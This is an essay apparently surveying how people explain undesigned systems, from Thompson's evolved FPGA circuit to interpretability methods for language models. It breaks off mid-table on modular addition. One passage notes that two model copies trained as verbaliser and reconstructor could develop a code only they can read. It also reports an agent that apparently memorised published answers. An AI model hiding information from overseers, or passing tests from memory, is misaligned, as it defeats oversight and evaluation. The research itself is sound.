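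Naur argues that people who have a program's theory can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is as it is, and modify the program in keeping with its design, and that documents don't enable others to do these things. To modify the program, they must see how a new demand resembles what it already does, and he thinks rules can't capture such resemblances any more than they can capture the resemblance between two faces. He holds that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

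The Antikythera mechanism is a good test of this claim because everyone who had its theory died about two thousand years ago. Freeth and colleagues can do all three things for their reconstruction. They can relate its parts to the sky and explain why a gear has 63 teeth, and they extended the design by using a bearing with no other known purpose to drive the hand for the lunar nodes.

Naur could reply that the interpreters had astronomy as well as the documentation. But very little of that astronomy came to them from the makers, so he would be conceding that interpreters can get the necessary knowledge elsewhere. A better reply would be that they built a new theory instead of recovering the old one. He warns that a revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with the text, and the disagreement over Fragment D shows how hard it is to rule this out.

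"Strictly impossible" is therefore too strong, unless it means only that nobody can be sure of having recovered the makers' own theory. His practical warning holds up better. Understanding a machine of a few dozen gears this well took more than a century, even though it imitated something everyone can observe. The industrial monitoring system in his other example had about 200,000 lines of code, and much of a program's structure depends on choices that aren't constrained by anything as regular as a planet's motion.

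### When the makers never had a theory

Nobody has ever had the theory of a trained network in Naur's sense, so in his terms the network is a program that was never alive. An interpreter has no original theory to get wrong, but Naur's warning that fitting a theory to an existing program text is difficult, frustrating and slow still applies.

On Thomasson's account, the makers have authority over the network as a whole but not over what is inside it. They set out to make a digit classifier, and they know what one is. But she points out that some products of human activity are not artifacts in the strict sense. When people keep taking the shortest route across a field, they wear a path that none of them intended to make. A circuit in a network is more like the path, because nobody had a prior idea of the circuit for it to match.

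Dennett's approach suits networks better because it does not require a designer. He applies it to the products of natural selection, and he imagines a robot whose design has changed in response to its environment. Its designers didn't foresee the changes and can't decipher them. Their opinions would be valuable evidence, but someone who studied the robot in its present circumstances might interpret its internal states better than they could.

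The weaknesses of this approach matter more for networks than for the Antikythera mechanism. Interpreters of the mechanism could guess what a gear was for because they knew the astronomy its makers used, but a network may use a method that matches nothing in human science or engineering. Engineers have had the same difficulty with electronic circuits that computers evolved by trial and error, where no person chose how the parts should work together.

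## What can be explained about a device that was never designed?

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer search for an electronic circuit that could distinguish a high tone from a low one. The search produced a circuit that worked almost perfectly, but Thompson did not know how it worked. He knew its purpose and had a full record of how it came about, so the circuit is a good test of how much a device's purpose and history explain about how it works.

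### A circuit found by trial and error

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes running the search on a real chip rather than in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells that a user can rewire by writing bits into its memory. Each cell applies a simple logical operation, such as AND, to signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell needs 18 bits to set, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit.

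The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which jump between high and low, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or an external component, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 cells.

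The search started from 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave it a score of roughly

score = | average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |,

with a correction so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones. High scorers were more likely to be parents, and the computer usually spliced two parents together and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

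The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson says would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

The chip's manufacturer intended the cells as logic gates, in which a voltage counts only as high or low. But a gate is made of a few transistors, which can also produce voltages in between. The search scored circuits only on their final output, so it kept whatever worked, whether or not the cells behaved as logic gates. The manufacturer's account of what a cell does is reliable in ordinary use, but it was not a reliable guide to this circuit.

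### Cells that seemed to do nothing

Thompson first traced every path through the circuit and removed the cells and wires that could not affect the output. That left about half of them. A program then picked cells at random, held each one's output constant, and left it that way if the circuit still worked. The program missed some cells that mattered little individually but noticeably together, so Thompson checked those by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

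Thirty-two cells mattered to the circuit's performance, including some with no path to the output. One cell's result went to no other cell, although two other signals passed through it. Holding that result constant still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The 1,800 bits did not fully determine the behaviour either. When Thompson loaded the best string into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Warming the chip with a light bulb, or opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, shifted the frequencies the circuit could separate. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found similar variation in newer chips. They loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and it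 ran at a different speed on each, from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second.

Neural networks are easier to study in this respect, because the same weights compute essentially the same function on any computer. An investigator can also copy a network exactly and experiment on the copy.

### What the later analysis explained

Thompson later returned to the circuit with Paul Layzell, and they first drew it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The diagram contained loops, around which signals might circulate in ways that logic doesn't describe. They noticed that a high input broke the loops in two of the circuit's three parts, because one input can sometimes determine a gate's output whatever the others are, as a zero does for an AND gate. These two parts settled into fixed values within 20 billionths of a second and stayed there until the input fell. The third part, a loop that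 holds the output steady, was also static.

This made the circuit's success very puzzling. Its output changed only right after the input fell, and it depended on how long the input had been high (50 millionths of a second for the high tone and 500 for the low one). Yet the circuit had apparently been inactive for nearly all of that time.

Thompson and Layzell searched hard for hidden activity. They measured the chip's power consumption, which dropped to its resting level. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and built a detector for pulses too short to see. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could distinguish the tones.

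They then found a useful clue in the circuit's first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. They found similar oscillations inside the first part of the final circuit and worked out how the other two parts turned the first 100 billionths of a second of oscillation into a steady output. A simulation reproduced this step. It also explained the apparently unconnected cells, which lay on or beside the path of these signals and finely adjusted their timing.

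The researchers never found out how the length of a pulse set the starting state of the oscillation. They ruled out circulating pulses and heating, among other things, and guessed that some stray capacitance in the chip was slowly charging or discharging.

Thompson and Layzell could still answer a practical engineering question, whether the circuit might suddenly fail after working for a long time. The search could not have tested for this, because each trial lasted only five seconds. But every high half of the input wave returned the circuit to the same stable state, so errors could not build up over many cycles. They concluded that such failures were very unlikely. They argued that evolved devices may not divide into parts with separate functions, and that investigators should then ask precise questions like this one instead of demanding a role for every part. Their answer is convincing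 about accumulating errors but less reassuring about ageing, since nobody knows how an unidentified physical effect will change as the chip gets older.

The record of the search showed Thompson and Layzell where to look, but it did not contain the explanation. Nobody had designed the circuit's ancestor either, and the two had to put it on an oscilloscope too. Most of all, they needed a general knowledge of electronics, which any competent engineer could have supplied.

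### Explaining a network by its recipe

The makers of a neural network are in much the same position as Thompson. Lillicrap and Kording propose that, at least for now, people should explain a network by its goal, learning rule and architecture, because these are what they understand.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, and that much of the world doesn't reduce to rules. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No principle generates this list, so a system that knows about balloons has to store it. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed networks made no sense to people. They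 suggest dividing the explanation into a short recipe that people can understand and a mass of data that they can't.

The recipe is also more useful than a trained network for building things, because someone who knows it can change it and train a network for another task. Without that knowledge, a trained image classifier is of little use beyond its own task.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a language for describing trained networks compactly. They say such a language would let people write the weights of a powerful network directly, without training. GPT-6 Astra's hand-set weights for Breakout meet this standard for a simple game, but its attempt at handwritten digits fell far short.

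One difficulty with the proposal is that its recipe is short only if it leaves out the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an account of vision must include all of ImageNet. It notes that only certain sets of weights perform well, so these sets may share properties that would allow a shorter description.

A more serious difficulty is that similar training can produce models that work differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small models that learned to classify strings of brackets. A model could get every training example right either by counting the opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nested properly. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but does not nest. On such strings, some models followed the counting rule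 and others the nesting rule, a difference that their shared goal can't explain.

The researchers could usually predict that a model would follow the nesting rule if they found attention operations inside it that tracked nesting. But these operations predicted the rule even in cases where the model did not rely on them to apply it. Looking inside the model gave the researchers information that the goal did not, but the operations that reliably predicted the rule were not necessarily the mechanism that applied it.

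A complete training recipe would include the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and would determine every weight in the network. But the only general way to find out what those weights are is to run the training, which just produces another copy of the network.

### Reading a model through its history

Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher, thinks people should study training more closely. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticises researchers for explaining finished models without considering how they developed. She compares this to how Europeans misunderstood cuckoos. For centuries, they thought a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of hospitality. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, they could see that the host bird was being tricked.

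Some structures in a network might have lost their original function, like the human tailbone, and others might be side effects that never had one. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, gives an example. Researchers once hoped to understand image classifiers through "selective" neurons, which respond to one class of object, such as dogs. Later experiments found that these neurons harmed performance, and a study of training then explained them as a leftover from its early stages.

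The experiments on performance showed that the neurons were not helping, and the history explained why they were there. Saphra accepts this distinction between what experiments and history can explain, writing that causal claims require interventions, in which researchers change something and observe the result. Biderman and colleagues describe a case where researchers intervened on the training itself. Language models suddenly develop an internal structure that follows grammar, and soon afterwards get much better at grammatical tasks. Researchers changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

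A model's training history can also help decide between two interpretations that would be harder to tell apart from the final weights alone. Saphra's collaborators had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which handled unfamiliar text differently. One cluster might simply have contained slower learners that would eventually join the other. The team examined several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and found that some models did move to the better cluster, but that those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it.

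She also grants that some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. (She adds that brains are refrigerators, a joke about how wrong an obvious function can be.)

How far one model's history applies to another depends on the level of detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained from different seeds. Their large-scale structure developed in very similar ways, but the models differed in details that the researchers did not trace to a cause. Biderman and colleagues report that circuits often use the same general method across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons involved change. In other settings, even the general method varies.

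### A physics of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that researchers are beginning to develop a mathematical theory of training, called "learning mechanics". It says the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since anyone running the training can record every number involved. Like the physics of gases, the theory would mostly describe totals and averages instead of following each weight.

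Its clearest results come from very simple networks. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and should learn to multiply by *s* overall. Let *p* = *w*₁*w*₂ be the product it has reached so far, and let the loss be ½(*s* − *p*)². If the two weights start out equal and small, gradient descent with very small steps gives

d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(*s* − *p*).

While *p* is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2*s*, so the network learns a strong pattern sooner than a weak one. Starting from 0.001, *p* gets halfway to its target in about 1.0 unit of time if *s* = 4, and in about 3.5 units if *s* = 1. Under certain assumptions, the training of larger networks of this type can be separated into many equations like this one, and the networks learn the strongest correlations in the data first.

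Realistic networks also tend to learn simple things first. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted inputs, could account for almost all of a network's early improvement. The best-known regularity in large models is that the final loss follows a power law in the amount of data, the size of the network and the computing power, so each tenfold increase in data, for instance, cuts the loss by the same proportion. Companies use these laws to plan their training runs, although no theory can yet reliably predict how steep the curve will be.

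These are predictions about what training tends to produce. Even in the two-weight network, the equation shows that the product will approach 4, but the weights may both end up at 2 or both at −2, depending on where they started. That difference is harmless, unlike the difference between counting brackets and checking that they nest. A company may likewise forecast a large model's loss quite accurately without knowing how the model will achieve it. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers still can't reliably predict which passages of its training text a large model will memorise.

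Simon and colleagues do not expect their theory to replace interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and concede that the mathematics is too low-level to deal with meaning on its own.

Interpretability researchers commonly base their methods on the assumptions that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that a mechanism occupies a limited part of the network. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. Similarly, Thompson and Layzell knew from electronics that they could trust their logic diagram while the input was high and the loops were broken, but they still had to work out what their particular circuit did.

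Simon and colleagues also hope to explain why the same mechanisms form in different models. They cite evidence that networks with different random seeds, structures and even kinds of data come to represent things in similar ways, and that the similarity increases as networks get larger and better. If this holds widely, an explanation of one model would often apply to others. But they acknowledge that the apparent similarity depends on how one measures it, and they list the question as open.

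Much of this work requires records that outsiders don't have. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that the seeds and checkpoints of most models are unavailable, and recommends a few open families, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, to researchers who need them. For most other models, outside investigators have at best the finished weights and must look for the mechanism there.

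## How do researchers look for an algorithm that nobody wrote?

Researchers who open up a trained network often have no list of candidate algorithms to check, whereas an engineer who takes apart an unfamiliar pump knows several ways a pump can work and can check which one fits. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that people usually build these models because nobody has an algorithm for the task, so researchers cannot know which algorithm to look for. Some networks even do things that no person can do, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

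*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two strategies. A researcher can start from the network, split it into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposals. In a language model, this might mean picking a unit and finding out which texts make it active. Or the researcher can start from a concept or algorithm that the network might use and try to locate it there, which might mean choosing "French" and finding out which units respond to French text.

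He and colleagues favour studying what a model does before searching for its circuits. They quote the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who wrote in 1961 that a wing would be "a most mystifying structure" to anyone who did not know that birds flew. Another neuroscientist, György Buzsáki, argues for the opposite order in brain research. He thinks researchers should first record what neurons do and then ask what functions they could serve, because everyday terms such as "memory" may be a poor guide to the brain.

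Image classifiers give some support to Buzsáki's worry. Sharkey and colleagues cite networks that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone searching such a network for a fish's outline would be looking for the wrong thing. In practice, most methods combine the two strategies, and all need the interpreter to supply something.

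### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the fact that a text is in French. They collect passages in many languages, label each one as French or not, run them through the model and record the activations *a* at one layer. They then fit a set of numbers *v* and a constant *c* so that

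score = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*

is high for French passages and low for the others. If the score also sorts new passages correctly, the layer carries information about whether a text is French.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, for information about more than 100 properties. They limited each probe to a few neurons, and sometimes to one, to find out where that information was.

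Researchers use their own knowledge when they choose the concept and the examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the examples are all names of people, some of them politicians, the probe can't distinguish neurons for politicians from neurons for politics in general, which also respond to "The Democratic Party". If the examples are politicians' names and random words, few of the random words will refer to people, so the probe may find neurons for people instead. Researchers have to anticipate likely confusions and include examples that rule them out.

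A probe's mistakes can help a researcher refine a concept. If a third of the French words in a test are nouns, and the probe has picked a neuron that responds only to French nouns, then every word it marks as French will be French, but it will miss the other two thirds. Gurnee and colleagues note that this pattern can mean the model represents something narrower than the researcher asked about, though the researcher still has to think of "French noun" and test for it.

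Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for and could define well enough to label. A probe can also succeed on activations that the network never uses. They therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network. In an example from He and colleagues, the words "I saw the boy and the girl" can continue with "was tall" or "were tall", depending on how one reads the grammar. Researchers used probes to find where a model represented the two readings, then altered that representation, which changed the model's prediction.

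*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing was especially popular between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of information present in activations. Researchers still use probes, but they are now more careful about what they conclude from a successful one.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes part of a network, often by setting its activations to zero, and observes what gets worse. But those activations may never be zero in normal use, so the network may behave oddly because the value is unusual rather than because it needed the information the part carried.

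Activation patching replaces the activation of one part of a model with that part's activation from another real input. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, trace the method to work from 2020, and it is now a standard tool. Sharkey and colleagues explain it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the Italy prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the France prompt, replace one part's activation with the saved one, and see whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

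To measure the effect, let *s* be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The share of the difference that the part accounts for is

effect = (*s*_France − *s*_patched) / (*s*_France − *s*_Italy).

If *s* is 6 on the French prompt, −6 on the Italian prompt and −3 after the swap, the effect is 9/12, or 75%. The researcher repeats this for every part of interest. Each swap needs another run of the model, so in large models researchers often estimate the effects with calculus first and then test the most promising parts directly.

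Patching finds the parts responsible for a difference between two inputs, so the interpreter has to use their own knowledge to choose a second prompt that differs from the first in a way worth studying. The swap between France and Italy can show which parts carry information about the country, but not which parts carry what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. To find those, the interpreter could compare "the capital of France is" with "the currency of France is".

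Researchers use patching to find circuits like the one that closes quotation marks. They choose a task, patch the model to find the parts that matter for it, then propose and test a role for each part. Sharkey and colleagues write that this last step depends on intuition and many rounds of trial and error, although published papers usually present only the final description.

They also warn that researchers have picked tasks that are easy to define and study, which makes the method look easier than it is. Even on those tasks, a circuit can closely match the model's average performance but poorly predict what the model does with a particular input.

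### Sparse autoencoders

Studying a network neuron by neuron is difficult because most neurons seem to perform several functions. One explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these features without starting from a list of concepts. The method adapts a technique that neuroscientists used in the 1990s to break natural images into simple elements, which turned out to resemble what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

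The autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The first half turns an activation vector *h* (the list of activations at one place in the model) into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, most of which should be zero. The second half tries to rebuild *h* by adding up a learned direction *d*ᵢ for each active feature. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖*h* − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ|.

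The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty works. Suppose that *h* = (3, 4) and that the autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild *h* exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a total strength of 7, or as 5 times the third alone, with a total strength of 5. The penalty favours the second, which uses a single feature.

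Barez and colleagues explain that each direction must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. They also note that the penalty makes the autoencoder understate how strong a feature is. With λ = 0.1, the best strength for the third direction is 4.95, not 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features.

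The method produces a numbered list of directions, or features. It does not require them to mean anything to people, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) emphasise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which each feature is most active and names what they have in common. Researchers test a name by checking how well it predicts where the feature will be active on other texts, but a name for something merely correlated with the feature can also pass.

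This naming step depends heavily on what the interpreter already believes and what they happen to read. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

Researchers also choose the texts on which to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on conversations had one. Researchers therefore need some idea of where an interesting concept would appear, even if they don't name it in advance.

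Sparse autoencoders partly answer the problem He and colleagues raised, because they can find features that nobody thought to look for. But they leave a lot out. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions built from 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a complete list of features would not be an algorithm, because it would not explain how the network computes one feature from others.

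### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace which features drive which. The researchers, at Claude's developer Anthropic, first train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It also balances accuracy against sparsity, but it imitates what the model's layers do to activations, apart from the attention operations, instead of rebuilding the activations. The researchers then substitute it for the parts of the layers it imitates. The resulting "replacement model" chose the same next word as the original, a small 18-layer language model, on about half of a varied set of prompts.

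Half is not enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they add the remaining errors back in as separate items. They also hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ,

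where *a*ₛ is how active the source is and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the connection. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5.

Researchers draw these contributions as arrows between features to form an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and about 80% of the explained behaviour.

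In one example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour that word's first letter, and from there to features that favour "DAG". To check this, the researchers reversed the activations of the features for "Digital" in the original model. The features for writing "DA" became weaker, as the graph predicted.

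The researchers supplied the prompt and labelled and grouped the features by hand. For instance, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or capitalisation. The researchers treated the three as one because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. A person who groups features this way must already have an idea of what the model is doing.

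To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic, researchers used their knowledge of the task to choose a better way to visualize the model's features. They plotted how strongly each feature responded to every sum of two two-digit numbers. A feature that depends on the size of the total appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that depends on the final digits appears as a regular grid. For 36 + 59, they found one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the answer.

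When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit has its own path, but it did not fully capture how that path works.

Attribution graphs also leave out part of the computation. They show what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by directing attention.

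In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for popular models with public weights. Researchers outside the company can now draw these graphs for a model they did not make.

### Models that describe activations in words

More recently, researchers have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). A researcher can ask whether the activations encode that a text is in French, without collecting examples and training a probe, but still has to think of the question.

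Activation oracles learn partly from questions whose answers the researchers already know, and partly by predicting the words that come before or after the activations. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), their answers are often vague or made up. They can also be right in a misleading way, by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone.

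*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a question. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a short description, and the reconstructor predicts *h* from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery, the trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

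This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense, so the two copies could develop a code that only they can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. Much of the interpreter's prior knowledge in this method therefore comes from the way a language model writes summaries.

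The descriptions can be informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

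But the descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several words.

Šekrst and Geld think there is a more basic problem than false details. A successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does, just as a shelf mark locates a library book without summarising its plot. They accept that interventions like the one with the mouse show a causal connection, but argue that such tests often don't settle what the activation represents. This is a good reason to treat the descriptions as suggestions, which is largely how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them.

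Evidence on how much these methods add is mixed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an open model, Qwen3-8B, could identify facts such as the native language of a person who wrote an essay in English. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the essay. So the descriptions contained information that the model had but did not give when asked directly. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents predicted a model's behaviour no better with tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone.

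### Where do the hypotheses come from?

Methods that don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance can suggest an explanation that nobody was considering. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the prompt hinted at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated some foreign-language training prompts into English without translating the answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

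The descriptions narrowed the search, but people came up with the explanation about translation. They needed the company's own records to confirm it, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

Researchers are also trying to automate the guessing. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that studies one part of a circuit at a time. A person gives it the task, the circuit and 20 example prompts. In each round, the agent proposes three to five hypotheses and designs experiments to tell them apart, including its own prompt pairs for patching.

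One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find out what a part did when both people were doing something, the agent wrote a new sentence in which one person wrote a letter and the other read it.

The agent's conclusions agreed fairly well with published accounts of six circuits, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent's underlying model appeared to have memorized at least one of the publications, and could guess other answers from superficial clues. The agent also did no better than a system that interpreted a fixed set of results in a single pass.

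In one case, though, the agent had reason to disagree with the experts. They had described an attention head, a single attention operation, as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits built from known programs, which reduced the risk that the agents would answer from memory. One circuit computes, at each point in a sequence, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". One of its parts detects each "x" and another averages the results. The best agents chose the right role from five options for 79% of the parts and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Their detailed descriptions of the parts were worse, scoring at most 0.59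 out of 1.

Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses and failed more often at testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty. This suggests that testing hypotheses is now a bigger obstacle than proposing them, at least for these circuits. But the circuits count, sort and match symbols, and any competent programmer knows algorithms for these tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about the harder case that He and colleagues describe, in which nobody knows a suitable algorithm.

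A person still had to give both of these agents a circuit to explain. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) combines searching for features with proposing and testing explanations.

He and colleagues suggest borrowing hypotheses from elsewhere. In brain research, a leading account of how animals learn from rewards came from temporal difference learning, an algorithm that computer scientists had developed to solve planning problems. The algorithm adjusts its predictions whenever events turn out better or worse than expected, and neuroscientists later found groups of neurons that signal this kind of error.

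Knowing how a model was trained can also help. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so He and colleagues suggest that researchers studying how a model solves a simple cipher should expect it to favour likely words, rather than start by searching for a general code-breaking circuit. The training goal is something designers know, although for language models it is widely known.

Researchers can also start with tasks simple enough that they know what mathematical structure to expect, then use what they learn to guide the search in larger networks. Even then, a network may use a method they would not have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. Researchers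 understood this only in retrospect. Recognising the strategy took some knowledge of Fourier analysis, which nobody needs in order to train the network.

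## Do investigators with different mathematics find the same algorithm?

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, has become a standard test case in interpretability. Several groups have trained small networks to do it, reverse engineered them, and reported different algorithms. In most of these studies the interpreters made the networks themselves and knew the goal, the structure and the training history, so missing records can't explain why they disagreed. They could also run the networks on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

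### Clocks and pizzas

On a 12-hour dial, 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add on a dial with 59 numbers. Each network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores every possible answer *c*. The highest-scoring *c* is its answer. The training examples are pairs of numbers with their sums on this dial, with no explicit information that the numbers form a circle.

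*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies in which networks learned to represent numbers as points on a circle. A network stores the number *a* as the point (cos *ka*, sin *ka*), where *k* is the angle between one number and the next. On an ordinary clock, *k* is 30°. A network can use several circles, each with a different *k*.

The disagreement is about what happens next. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network added the two angles, as a clock hand does. This takes multiplication, because

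cos *k*(*a* + *b*) = cos *ka* cos *kb* − sin *ka* sin *kb*,

and the formula for the sine is similar. Comparing the total with the angle of each possible answer gives

clock score = cos *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*),

which is highest when *c* is correct.

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks instead start from the point halfway between *a* and *b*. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in exactly the opposite direction, and 1 and 2 also add up to 3. In fact, the midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 3 lie on a single line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions closest to each line look like opposite slices of a pizza. This method gives

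pizza score = |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The second factor is the clock score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre. With *k* = 30°, some of the scores are:

| Answer | 7 + 8, clock | 7 + 8, pizza | 1 + 7, clock | 1 + 7, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
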